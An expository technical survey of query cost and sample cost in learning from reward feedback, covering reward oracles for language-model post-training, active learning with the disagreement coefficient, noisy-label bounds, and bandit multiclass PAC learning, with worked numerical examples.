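# Query cost and sample cost in learning from reward feedback

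## The two costs and the two fractions

Learning from reward feedback is a form of machine learning in which the learner receives an input, proposes a response and gets a rating of that response, called the reward. The learner isn't shown a correct answer. Recommender systems and game-playing programs learn this way. So do large language models during post-training, when developers adjust a model that can already predict text so that it answers prompts well. In post-training, the input is a prompt, the response is a piece of text or a program, and the reward comes from a person, another model, or a test that the response passes or fails.

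Such a learner has two costs. The sample cost, T, is the number of inputs it observes. The query cost, Q, is the number of times it asks for the reward of a response. In ordinary supervised learning, every input arrives with its answer, so one count measures both. With rewards the two counts can differ, because the learner can ask for twenty ratings on one prompt and none on the next. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) makes this distinction for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where sample complexity counts the learner's interactions with its environment and query complexity counts its calls to human evaluators. The distinction matters because inputs and ratings can have very different prices. For example, a log of user questions costs almost nothing, but hiring a lawyer to rate the responses is expensive.

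### The setting

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) gives a definition general enough to use throughout. The learner receives T independent draws from a fixed distribution of inputs. On input i, it makes mᵢ reward queries and can choose each response based on the rewards it has already seen. It can also get candidate responses from a base model, the model from which training starts. It then outputs a rule for answering any input, which is tested on a fresh input from the same distribution. Q is the sum of the mᵢ, and any mᵢ can be zero.

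What the learner must achieve then needs three numbers. The quality level fixes how good the behaviour on a single input has to be, for instance a minimum reward or a minimum probability of a correct response. The required fraction, 1 − ε, is the share of inputs on which the learner has to reach that level. The confidence is the probability, over the luck of the draw during training, that the learner comes out meeting both. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use all three: their trained model must put probability at least 1 − t on the best responses, for all but a share ε of prompts, and their theorems hold with a stated confidence. (For them "best" means most probable under the base model, so the model supplies its own rewards.)

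Papers in this literature use the same letters for different quantities. Huang and colleagues write δ for the shortfall in quality, which this report calls t. In *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026), δ is the chance that training fails, and ε is the share of inputs that the finished classifier gets wrong. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) studies a set of actions with noisy rewards and no inputs, and its ε is the amount by which the chosen action may fall short of the best one.

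### What makes a reward expensive

The reward oracle is whatever returns the reward of a response. Most theory counts each call to it as one unit. This hides the fact that which part of the process takes the most resources depends on the oracle.

Getting feedback from a person takes time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts compared finished pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The open part of the benchmark has 220 tasks, with nine comparisons per task for each model, so grading one model at that rate takes roughly 2,000 expert hours. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,539 scores against a list of criteria and 1,530 pairwise preferences from practising lawyers, whose time was valued at about 48,500 dollars, or roughly 16 dollars a judgment. That figure is imputed, since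 many of the lawyers worked for free, and it mixes hourly rates of 1,000 and 125 dollars. The lawyers' comparisons took less than half as long as their scores and were far better at recovering the order of quality that the researchers had built into the responses. GDPval's experts agreed with each other on only 71 percent of comparisons, so a learner that needs a dependable reward from people has to ask more than once, and every repeat counts towards Q.

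Calls to a model judge are cheap, and the main drawback is error. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, not far below the rate at which experts agreed with each other, but Patwardhan and colleagues still do not consider it a full substitute for them. In newer results, the error depends heavily on what the judge has to decide. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark whose criteria are objective checks such as computed values and required fields, the automatic grader differed from the human majority on 3.8 percent of criteria. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models marked student projects that teaching assistants had already marked, and the average gap between a model's marks and the assistants' ranged from 13.9 to 48.1 points out of 100.

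That comparison covers at most 56 projects, and the models worked from a slightly altered rubric, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern is useful. GPT-6 Sol had the largest gap and was almost always too harsh, yet its marks correlated with the assistants' at 0.61, compared with 0.46 for Haiku 4.5, which had a gap of only 14.0. A harsh judge is acceptable if the learner only needs to know which of two responses is better, but not if the learner's quality level is a minimum mark.

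An automatic checker runs a program against tests or hands a proof to a proof verifier. Most of the effort goes into building and maintaining the checker, and each verdict takes little once it exists. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain that testing code changes requires a separate software environment for every repository, with the right dependencies, tests and scripts. Even automated pipelines can build these environments for only a limited share of repositories. In their training runs, producing an attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, while scoring it took 41 to 180 seconds. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports much the same for formal verification, where a shorter time limit on the verifier does not shorten a training step. Maintenance, which is less visible, includes finding broken tasks. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) reports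 running all 14,601 of its task environments before training to find broken ones, and its records mark 6.9 percent of instances as invalid, most of them because they fail their own initial state. A learner that keeps querying a broken instance wastes those queries because it can never earn the reward.

A learned judge can sometimes replace the checker. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to inspect the repository and judge a change without running it. On one test set, it ranked a correct change above an incorrect one only about 81 percent of the time. A coding model trained on its rewards still solved 62.0 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software issues, compared with 62.4 percent for one trained on real test results.

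Generating responses also takes compute, and *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) counts calls to the generator separately from reward queries. Q doesn't include generation, which is reasonable when people do the scoring but more doubtful when a checker does, as the timings from *Dockerless* show.

### Scored inputs and required inputs

The goal specifies the required fraction, which is the share of inputs on which the trained learner must behave well. The training procedure determines the scored fraction, which is the share of observed inputs on which the learner obtains at least one reward. The two are easy to confuse because both are shares of inputs and both can be 90 percent. But requiring good behaviour on 99 percent of inputs does not by itself require scoring 99 percent of the training inputs.

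Many formal protocols fix the scored fraction at one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026), the learner receives exactly one reward for each prompt before the next arrives. Hutton and colleagues likewise allow one yes-or-no answer per training example. Q therefore equals T regardless of the required quality, and results about such protocols don't show whether the learner needed a reward on every input, because it could not decline one.

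The required fraction has a complication of its own, which is that most theorems bound an average. Write err(x) for the probability that the learner's response to input x is wrong, and e for the average of err(x) over all inputs. Suppose that a share s of inputs have error t or more. Those inputs alone contribute at least s·t to the average, so s·t ≤ e, and therefore s ≤ e/t. This is Markov's inequality, and it turns an average into a statement about individual inputs:

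**average error e gives quality 1 − t on all but a share e/t of inputs.**

*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) uses the same step to get from a language model's average error over contexts to the share of contexts where its predictions are far off.

By Markov's inequality, a learner with an average error of 1 percent is right at least 90 percent of the time on all but 10 percent of inputs, and at least half the time on all but 2 percent. Using the same inequality to guarantee that the learner is right 99 percent of the time on 99 percent of inputs requires an average error of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. Yet a learner could just meet that goal with an average error as high as 1.99 percent, if it always failed on 1 percent of inputs and had a 1 percent error on the rest. The Markov step can therefore require an average error about 200 times smaller than the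 goal needs.

The gap between the average error and the share of bad inputs is often smaller. If the learner always gives the same response to the same input, err(x) is either 0 or 1, so the two are equal and t drops out. A language model that samples its responses can come close to this. Huang and colleagues prove that if a model puts more than half its probability on one response, picking the most probable next token at every step returns that response. Quality just above one half is then enough, and an average error of e means good behaviour on all but about 2e of the inputs.

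### When nothing carries over

It is easy to construct a case where the learner must query a fixed fraction of the inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and the learner has the full list. Each input has 10 candidate responses, exactly one of which is correct, chosen at random and independently for each input. In each query, the learner names a candidate and the oracle replies, without error, whether it is correct. The learner may be wrong 10 percent of the time on average.

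Searching one input until the answer is known takes 5.4 queries on average. The learner finds the correct candidate on each of queries 1 through 9 with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.1, all nine queries fail and the learner identifies the answer by elimination. The average is therefore (1 + 2 + … + 9)/10 + 9/10 = 5.4. On an input it doesn't search, the learner can only guess, and it is wrong with probability 0.9.

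If the learner searches s inputs and guesses on the others, its average error is 0.9 × (1,000 − s)/1,000. To keep this at or below 0.1, it can leave at most 111 inputs unsearched, so it must search at least 889. This takes 889 × 5.4, or about 4,800, queries.

Spreading the effort evenly across inputs is worse. After t queries on an input and then a guess, the learner is right with probability at most (t + 1)/10. This is a special case of a more general inequality of Hutton and colleagues, in which each query tests a single candidate. Making up to eight queries on every input would therefore meet the target, but it takes an expected 5.2 queries per input, or 5,200 in total. It takes more because queries become more valuable as a search goes on, and a learner that stops early skips the most valuable ones. With r candidates left, one more query raises the chance of ending up right by 1/r, so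 the first query adds a tenth and the ninth adds a half.

This also shows that 4,800 queries is the minimum. Stopping after at most t queries takes t(21 − t)/20 queries in expectation and adds t/10 to the chance of being right, which works out to (21 − t)/2 queries per additional correct answer. This ratio is lowest at t = 9, where it is 6. Guessing everywhere yields 100 correct answers on average and the target is 900, so every plan needs at least 800 × 6 = 4,800 queries.

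The scored fraction here is about 89 percent regardless of the list's length, so with 2,000 inputs the learner needs about 9,600 queries. Requiring more accuracy hardly changes the number of queries. An average error of 1 percent takes 989 searches and about 5,340 queries, and zero error takes 5,400 queries. The example attains Markov's bound exactly because the unsearched ninth of the inputs, each with error 0.9, accounts for the entire average error of 0.1.

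Without the list, inputs arrive at random and sometimes repeat, so the two fractions differ. The learner must now observe about 2,190 arrivals to see 889 different inputs. It makes the same number of reward queries as before, because a repeated input needs no new query. It therefore queries rewards for only about 40 percent of arrivals, and it performs just as well after training.

### The price of one input, and what lowers it

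Nobody can list the possible responses of a language model, so the learner has to draw candidates from the base model and have them scored. Let α be the base model's success rate on an input, the probability that one draw is correct. The number of draws up to the first success then averages 1/α. At a success rate of 1 percent that is 100 queries, and for a 95 percent chance of at least one success the learner needs 299. (At α = 0.1 the average is 10, more than the 5.4 above, because independent draws repeat candidates that have already failed.)

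Over many inputs, the query cost per input is the average of 1/α, and a few hard inputs can account for most of it. Suppose that 900 inputs have a success rate of one half and 100 have a success rate of one in a thousand. Searching until every input has a correct response takes about 1,800 queries for the easy inputs and 100,000 for the hard ones. A learner that gives up on an input after ten draws uses about 2,800 queries in total and still finds a correct response for roughly 900 inputs. So when success rates are uneven, letting the learner fail on a tenth of the inputs can cut the query cost by a factor of 36. In the ten-candidate example, where every input was equally hard, allowing the same failure rate cut the query cost by 11 percent.

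All these calculations assume that a reward on one input gives no information about any other. With generalisation, the number of queries may no longer be proportional to the number of inputs. If the 1,000 inputs in the ten-candidate example fall into 20 known groups of 50, and all inputs in a group share the same correct candidate, the learner searches one input in each of 18 groups and finishes after about 97 queries. Q then depends on the number of separate things to find out rather than the number of inputs.

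Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu obtain a less tidy version of this for a model that is linear in fixed features. The margin, γ, measures how clearly those features separate the correct response from wrong ones. The likelihood quantile, α, is the success rate that the base model exceeds on all but about a share e of inputs. Up to constants and logarithms, their learner reaches average error e with T = 1/(γ²e) inputs and Q = (1/α + 1/e)/γ² queries. On each input, the learner has the current model's own response scored and searches for a better one only if that response is wrong. Because the features carry over from one input to the next, it needs only about 1/γ² searches in the whole run. With γ = 0.1 and α = e = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the learner uses 10,000 inputs and makes about 20,000 queries, whereas a separate search on each input would have taken a million. Generalisation therefore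 reduces the number of queries per input from 100 to 2, but the scored fraction is still one.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) arrives at a similar division for a different algorithm. The algorithm uses about d/ε queries to check every training instance, where d reflects the complexity of what the learner has to learn. The queries whose number depends on the base model's coverage include those used to search only a chosen subset of about d instances.

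Lowering the scored fraction itself requires a learner that can detect when a query is unnecessary. The oldest approach is active learning, in which the learner selects which inputs to query. Wang and colleagues apply it to human comparisons. Their procedure keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far and requests a comparison only when those functions disagree noticeably about a new response. The number of comparisons then depends on how complex the reward function is and how precisely it must be learned. An algorithm that needs ten times as many episodes at the same precision needs no more comparisons, so its scored fraction can be a tenth as large.

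## Buying labels on selected inputs, 1994 to 2014

In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994), Cohn, Atlas and Ladner separated query cost from sample cost in supervised learning. Their learner first draws an input without its label, then decides whether to request the label. They called this selective sampling and gave speech recognition as an example, since recordings are plentiful but labelling speech segments is laborious.

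Most later work concerns classifiers that call each input positive or negative. With two possible responses, one correct label reveals the reward of both, so a learner has no reason to query the same input twice unless labels can be wrong. Q is then the number of labels requested, and Q/T is the scored fraction. Since a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, ε can stand for both its average error and its share of bad inputs.

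### A threshold on a line

Suppose the inputs lie on a line. Every input at or above some unknown point w is positive, and every input below it is negative. The learner has to find a classifier that is wrong on at most 1 percent of inputs, with 95 percent confidence.

A learner that buys every label can put its threshold at the lowest positive input it has seen. It is wrong only on inputs between w and that point. Its error exceeds 1 percent only if none of its T inputs fell in the 1 percent of the distribution just above w. The probability of this is 0.99^T, which drops below 5 percent at T = 299.

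The learner needs all 299 inputs but very few of their labels. Sorted along the line, the inputs are a run of negatives followed by a run of positives, so the learner only has to find where the labels change. There are 300 possible places, and a binary search finds the right one with at most nine labels. The other 290 labels follow from these. If the target is 0.1 percent, the learner needs 2,995 inputs and 12 labels. A target ten times stricter therefore requires ten times as many inputs but only three more labels, and the fraction of inputs labeled falls from 3 percent to 0.4 percent. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, states the general pattern that, for a target error ε, the number of inputs T grows like 1/ε and the number of labels Q grows like log(1/ε).

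### Buying a label only where classifiers disagree

Binary search needs the whole list of inputs at once, and it needs them in order. Selective sampling works on inputs that arrive one at a time, and in principle it works for any kind of classifier:

1. The learner starts with every classifier in some class, for instance all thresholds on a line or all straight lines in a plane.
2. An input arrives without its label.
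3. If all the remaining classifiers give the input the same label, the learner accepts that label and pays nothing.
4. If any two of them disagree, the learner buys the label and discards every classifier that got it wrong.

The region of disagreement is the set of inputs on which the remaining classifiers disagree. At the end, the learner can return any remaining classifier. The correct classifier also remains, so the two can differ only inside the region, and the error is at most the region's probability.

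The third step assumes that the class contains the correct classifier and that labels are never wrong. Under those assumptions, a deduced label always matches the one the learner would have bought. After T inputs the learner therefore has the same information as if it had bought all T labels, so the method reduces Q and leaves T unchanged.

For a threshold w, the region of disagreement is the gap between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive, so the learner requests the i-th label only if the i-th input is closer to w than every earlier input on its side. At most two of the first i inputs are the closest on their side, and the i-th is as likely as any other to be one of them, so the learner requests its label with probability at most 2/i. The expected number of labels over 299 inputs is a little below 2/1 + 2/2 + … + 2/299, because one side may still be empty early on.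 The learner therefore requests about 11 labels on average if w is in the middle of the distribution, and fewer if it isn't. That is about two more than binary search, even though the inputs come in random order.

Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit the labels so far, so Cohn and colleagues first considered training one network and requesting labels where its output was neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. This could fail badly. In one test, the positive inputs lay inside two triangles, and the initial random sample missed one of them. The network's output was clearly negative there, so the learner never requested labels in that triangle. To fix this, they trained two networks on the same labels, one pushed to classify as much of the input space as possible as positive and the other as little as possible, and requested labels only where the two disagreed.

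They tried this on a power grid, where deciding whether a given load was safe meant solving a slow system of equations. Training on 500 random labels and 2,000 selected ones gave an error of 4.21 percent, compared with 4.82 percent for 2,500 random labels. The gain was real but small, and it came from a single round of selection. On an artificial problem with a 25-input network and more rounds, the error fell almost exponentially with the number of labels until it reached about 1.5 percent.

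### The disagreement coefficient

How much the method saves depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks. Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007, the disagreement coefficient. Let h* be the correct classifier, and let the distance between two classifiers be the share of inputs on which they differ. Let DIS(r) be the set of inputs on which at least one classifier within distance r of h* disagrees with h*. The definition, as *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) gives it, is

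**θ = the largest value of Pr(DIS(r))/r over all r > 0** (strictly, the supremum).

A small θ means that nearly correct classifiers make their mistakes in the same few places. For thresholds, a classifier at distance r from h* has its threshold to the left or right of w, with probability r between the two. The region where at least one of these classifiers disagrees with h* has probability 2r, so θ is 2.

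The label bound follows in three steps. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. A standard result for passive learning, in which the learner buys every label, is that after i labels every classifier that still fits has error at most about d/i, ignoring logarithms. The remaining classifiers therefore all lie within distance d/i of h*, and the next input falls where they disagree with probability at most about θ·d/i. Adding this up over T inputs gives θ·d·log T. Since T only has to be about d/ε, the result is

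**Q ≈ θ·d·log(1/ε), with T ≈ d/ε.**

*Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) gives this bound, up to further logarithmic factors, for the case where labels have no noise and the class contains the correct classifier. For thresholds with T = 299, the rough estimate θ·d·log T is 2 × 1 × 5.7 = 11.4, close to the direct count of 11.

θ depends on the class, the distribution of inputs and which classifier is correct, and the bound does not guarantee that it is small. Beyond the one-dimensional case, the most favourable example Dasgupta reports is linear separators through the centre of a sphere, with inputs spread evenly over its surface. About d·log(d/ε) labels are enough for active learning in this case, while passive learning needs about d/ε. The saving can disappear if the separators don't have to pass through the centre.

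### Rare positives

This problem arises even on a line if the positives form an interval instead of everything above a threshold. Until the learner finds a positive, a small interval around any new input still fits all the labels so far, so the learner has to request every label. *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) shows the same problem with rectangles in a plane, where each negative label removes only a single point from the region of disagreement. If the true rectangle has zero probability, the learner requests every label for as long as it runs.

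If a fraction p of inputs are positive, finding the first positive takes about 1/p labels on average. That input lies inside the interval, so the learner can then locate the two ends by binary search. With ε = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, 736 inputs are enough, and the two searches take at most 18 labels. The total is about 23 labels on average if 20 percent of inputs are positive, and about 68 if 2 percent are.

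If the target is ten times stricter, at ε = 0.001, the total rises only to about 30 when 20 percent of inputs are positive. But if only 0.2 percent are positive, again twice the allowed error rate, the total is about 525, nearly all of it needed to find the first positive.

Dasgupta proves that choosing inputs more cleverly cannot avoid this. Suppose the line is divided into 100 intervals, each with a probability of about 1 percent, and either every input is negative or exactly one interval is positive. A negative label rules out only the interval it came from, so the learner has to query about half of the intervals to have an even chance of finding the positive one. In general, the learner needs about 1/ε labels for some of these targets, however many unlabelled inputs it has. The theorem requires each alternative to differ from "all negative" on slightly more than ε of the inputs, and it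 applies to a learner that has to succeed whichever target is true. The same is true of straight-line boundaries in a plane when the inputs lie on a circle, because a line can cut off an arbitrarily small arc.

Much of this labeling serves only to make the learner certain. If every input is negative, a learner that guesses so at the start is right without any labels, and the 100 labels only rule out the alternatives. When the learner has to become accurate eventually but doesn't need to know when it has, active learning needs asymptotically fewer labels than passive learning for essentially every class of finite VC dimension.

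The disagreement coefficient, θ, also grows when positives are rare. For an interval containing a fraction p of the inputs, θ is the larger of 4 and 1/p, so it is 5 when 20 percent of inputs are positive and 50 when 2 percent are. The resulting bound in the 2 percent case is too pessimistic because it multiplies 50 by a logarithm, although the learner searches for a positive only once. *Activized Learning* (2011) points out that bounds based on θ can exceed those based on Dasgupta's splitting index, and that the disagreement method is sometimes not the best one.

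Extra inputs can sometimes replace labels. In one of Dasgupta's examples, almost all inputs lie on a circle at height 1 in three-dimensional space, and the classifiers are planes through the origin. A plane can cut off a tiny arc of this circle, which recreates the rare-positive problem. But a small share τ of inputs lie on a second circle of the same size at height 0, and every plane that cuts off such an arc divides the second circle exactly in half. The learner can find the two crossing points there by binary search. The midpoint of each half lies directly below the middle of the corresponding arc of the first circle, so the learner can find one positive and one negative on the first circle and locate the ends of the tiny arc by binary search between them. Q falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), but the learner has to observe at least about 1/τ inputs to encounter the useful ones.

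A learner that can invent its own inputs still generally has to search for the rarer label. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies linear separators on normally distributed inputs, with a learner that can query any point. Its algorithm uses min(1/p, 1/ε) + d queries, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the share of the rarer label. This is close to the best possible when labels can be noisy. Without noise, the learner could find the rarer label quickly by querying points extremely far from the origin, but even an exponentially small amount of noise can make those labels useless.

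### Noisy labels

When labels are noisy, one wrong label is enough to make the original method discard the correct classifier permanently. The learner may then converge on a wrong classifier no matter how many labels it requests.

Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, extended the method to noisy labels and guaranteed that it doesn't need substantially more labels than passive learning. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) gives another repair. Its learner discards a classifier only when its measured error exceeds the lowest measured error by more than chance could explain. The learner buys each label with a probability q that depends on how much the remaining classifiers differ, and it weights each label it buys by 1/q so that the selection doesn't distort the measured errors. If the learner counts only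 right and wrong answers, q is always 0 or 1, and the learner again buys labels where the remaining classifiers disagree.

Let ν be the lowest error rate that any classifier in the class can achieve. It includes errors caused by wrong labels and by any mismatch between the class and the truth. The learner now has to reach an error rate of ν + ε, where ε is the error allowed beyond ν.

Noise stops the region of disagreement from shrinking to nothing. Two classifiers that each have error ν can differ on as much as 2ν of the inputs, and if they are equally good, no number of labels is guaranteed to separate them. The remaining classifiers can therefore stay about 2ν apart, and the learner keeps buying labels on up to about θ·2ν of the inputs. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the method of Dasgupta and colleagues buys on the order of νT + d·log²T labels when θ is bounded. The table shows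 the values of this expression for d = 10, with all constants set to one and natural logarithms.

| Inputs observed, T | Scored fraction, no noise | Scored fraction, ν = 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 11.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 10.2% |

This is an upper bound, so it leaves open whether a better method could avoid the plateau. Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that for any class there are distributions on which an active learner needs about ν²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues strengthened this to d·ν²/ε². Their theorem covers any class with a finite VC dimension above 1, requires 2ε ≤ ν ≤ 1/4, and applies to any learner that succeeds with probability at least one half.

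The proof uses a hard distribution in which one input is very common and always positive. The other d − 1 inputs are rare, with a total probability of 2(ν + 2ε). At each rare input, the probability of a positive label is either above or below one half by ε/(ν + 2ε), and the learner has to find out which. For ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the more common label at each rare input comes up 58 percent of the time. Detecting a difference of b from one half takes about 1/b² labels, which is 144 here, so nine rare inputs take about 1,300. At ε = 0.001 the split is 51 to 49, and the learner needs about 94,000 labels for the nine inputs.

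A passive learner needs about d·ν/ε² labels, provided T is larger than d/ν. Dividing the active lower bound by this gives

**(d·ν²/ε²) / (d·ν/ε²) = ν.**

In the noise-dominated regime, where ε is at most half of ν, T and Q both grow as 1/ε², so their ratio stays constant. With d = 10 and ν = 0.1, going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.001 raises T from 10,000 to a million and Q from 1,000 to 100,000, again ignoring constants. In the construction, the ratio arises because an active learner can skip the common input, whose label is obvious, but needs as many labels as a passive learner on the rare ones. If it observes no more inputs than it needs, it has to request labels for a fraction of about 2(ν + 2ε) of them, which is 24 percent at ε = 0.01 and approaches 20 percent as ε shrinks.

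The theorems establish that the fraction is proportional to ν in the worst case, but they barely constrain its size. The proof of the lower bound uses a constant of 1/125, which makes the guaranteed minimum in the first example about 10 labels instead of 1,300. The upper bound of Beygelzimer and colleagues for a finite class has a leading term of 4θνT, which is 80 percent of the inputs when θ = 2 and ν = 0.1. With the same ν and θ above 2.5, the bound holds even if the learner buys every label.

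The lower bound also does not apply to every kind of noise. Suppose that in the threshold example every label is wrong with probability 10 percent, regardless of the input, and that repeated queries give independent answers. The learner can query each of its nine inputs seven times and take the majority, which takes 63 queries and fails with probability below 3 percent. For ε = 0.001 it takes 84 queries on 12 inputs, so the scored fraction still falls towards zero although ν is 10 percent. The bound does not apply here because the correct label for each input is much more likely than the wrong one, whereas in the hard distribution the difference between these probabilities, a form of the reward gap Δ, shrinks along with ε.

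In practice, learners have often bought more labels than the theory's best cases suggest. Beygelzimer and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method, built on decision trees, on five standard datasets. It bought between 40 and 82 percent of the labels, a fraction roughly three to six times the error rate of a passive learner on the same data. Its error was lower than the passive learner's on two datasets, slightly higher on two, and 13.8 percent compared with 13.0 on the fifth. In a separate test, a version closer to the theory learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s as well as a passive learner did, with less than a third of the labels. Hanneke describes the wider record as mixed, since active learning saved nothing in many applications and did worse than labelling at random in some.

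## Feedback on one response at a time, 2008 to 2026

A reward only shows whether the response the learner tried was good. With two possible responses, this is as informative as a label, but with K responses, a wrong guess still leaves K − 1 candidates.

Learning theorists call feedback on one response at a time bandit feedback, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who sees the payout only from the machine he plays. In the simplest version, the learner receives an input, picks one of K labels, and finds out whether that label is correct. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of images with more than 10,000 possible labels. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person can confirm that a picture shows a horse much faster than they can pick the right category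 from a long list. Whether this saves effort overall depends on how many more answers the learner needs.

### The factor K

Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari introduced this setting in 2008 with an algorithm called Banditron. It adapts the perceptron, which computes a score for every label and predicts the highest-scoring one. After a mistake, the perceptron raises the score of the correct label and lowers the score of the label it predicted. Bandit feedback identifies which score to lower but not which to raise. Banditron therefore predicts a random label on a small share of inputs. When such a guess is correct, it makes a larger update to compensate for how rarely this happens.

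Random guessing can also supply labels to any other learning method. With K possible labels, a uniformly random guess is correct with probability 1/K whatever the input, so the correctly guessed inputs and their labels form a fair labelled sample. The learner needs K rewards on average for each label. If a task takes 1,000 labelled inputs and has 100 possible labels, the learner needs about 100,000 inputs and as many rewards.

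Daniely, Sabato, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2011 that for some classes of classifiers, any learner needs on the order of K times as many examples with rewards as with labels, even when the class contains a perfect classifier. In the worst case, replacing labels with rewards therefore saves money only if a reward costs less than roughly 1/K of the price of a label.

Bandit feedback has a similar effect when inputs arrive in an arbitrary order and the learner is judged by how many mistakes it makes along the way. According to *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024), Auer and Long were the first to show, in 1999, that bandit feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most about K·log K for learners that don't randomise. Later work found classes that reach this limit. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal,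 2013) settled the case of linear classifiers with a margin γ, which the Banditron paper had left open. If a perfect classifier exists, the learner makes about K/γ² mistakes in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, which is on the order of 10,000 for 100 labels and a margin of 0.1. If no classifier is perfect, bandit feedback multiplies the number of mistakes beyond those of the best classifier by about √K.

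### Counting alternatives input by input

The 2011 results left a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds for most classes. Suppose there are 50 inputs whose labels are independent of each other, and one input has 100 possible labels while the other 49 have two each. The Natarajan dimension, the largest number of inputs at which the class allows a free choice between two labels, is 50. With K = 100, the number of rewards needed is between 50/ε and 5,000/ε under the 2011 bounds.

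Hanneke and colleagues closed this gap, up to logarithmic factors, with a quantity they call the bandit DS dimension. A set of label assignments to inputs x₁, …, x_d supports counts N₁, …, N_d if, for every i, each assignment has at least Nᵢ others in the set that differ from it only at xᵢ. The bandit DS dimension is the largest total N₁ + … + N_d that the class allows. The counts are added because only queries at xᵢ can distinguish assignments that differ only there, and each wrong guess eliminates one label. In the example, the 100-label input contributes 99 and the others contribute one each, so the dimension is 148, and the learner needs about 148/ε rewards.

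Their algorithm, ListCascade, gets there by narrowing down the candidates in stages:

1. The learner guesses uniformly among all K labels and keeps the inputs on which it was right.
2. From these, it learns a rule that assigns each input a list of about K/2 labels, which contains the correct one on nearly every input.
3. It then guesses only from these lists, so it is right about twice as often, and uses the new successes to learn lists half as long.
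4. After about log₂ K stages, each list has one label left.

In the early stages successes are rare, but the learner has little to learn because a long list already covers most inputs. For example, a list of 50 labels covers every input except the 100-label one. In the late stages the learner has to narrow down the labels for all 50 inputs, but by then its guesses are often right. No stage needs many more examples than the bandit DS dimension divided by ε.

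Hanneke and colleagues left open whether greater confidence requires only an additional ln(1/δ)/ε rewards, where δ is the chance that training fails. Four months later, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2026) showed in *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* that it can require far more. In their counterexample, each label consists of a group number between 1 and n, which is the same on every informative input, and a bit that varies. A wrong guess may mean that the learner named the wrong group or only the wrong bit. Ruling out one group with high confidence therefore takes many wrong guesses, and these provide no evidence about any other group. The number of rewards needed grows like n·ln(1/δ)/ε as long as ln(1/δ) is below n. With n = 100 and δ at one in a million, that is about 1,380/ε, ignoring constants. If greater confidence required only the additional ln(1/δ)/ε, the total would be about (199 + 14)/ε,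 or 213/ε, where 199 is the dimension.

### When no classifier is perfect

If the best classifier in the class makes mistakes, the learner's error rate has to come within ε of that classifier's. Even with full labels, this takes about 1/ε² inputs, multiplied by log(|H|/δ) for a finite class of |H| classifiers. Earlier bandit algorithms needed K/ε², where K is the number of labels. *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaced this with poly(K) + 1/ε², where poly(K) is a fixed power of K. As ε shrinks, the second term dominates, so the number of labels has little effect on the total.

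At first this was mainly a result about extremely small ε. The best version of the extra term for classification had reached K⁷ by 2025. With 100 labels this is 10¹⁴, which exceeds 1/ε² until ε falls below one in ten million. Erez, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits*, brought it down to K/ε, and proved that their bound is the best possible up to logarithmic factors:

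**T ≈ (s/ε² + K/ε)·log(|H|/δ).**

Here s is the maximum total reward across all K responses to one input. In classification, s = 1 because only one label is correct. The table gives the values for K = 100 and s = 1, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| ε | Full labels, 1/ε² | Older bandit bound, K/ε² | 2026 bound, 1/ε² + K/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
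| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,100,000 |

The improvement comes from making better-informed guesses. To estimate how often a particular classifier is right, a learner that guesses uniformly can use only the rounds in which its guess matches that classifier's, one in K. It must weight each success in those rounds by K, so each round's estimate has a variance of about K, and averaging the error down to ε takes K/ε² rounds.

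One of the two 2026 algorithms first uses about K/ε rounds to build a collection of classifiers, favouring those whose correct answers the collection doesn't yet cover. It then draws half of its guesses from random members of the collection and the other half uniformly at random. Labels that earn rewards now come up often, which reduces the variance to about s + εK. Dividing by ε² gives the two terms of the bound, s/ε² and K/ε. The method helps only when rewards are rare, because s is close to K when most responses to an input are good.

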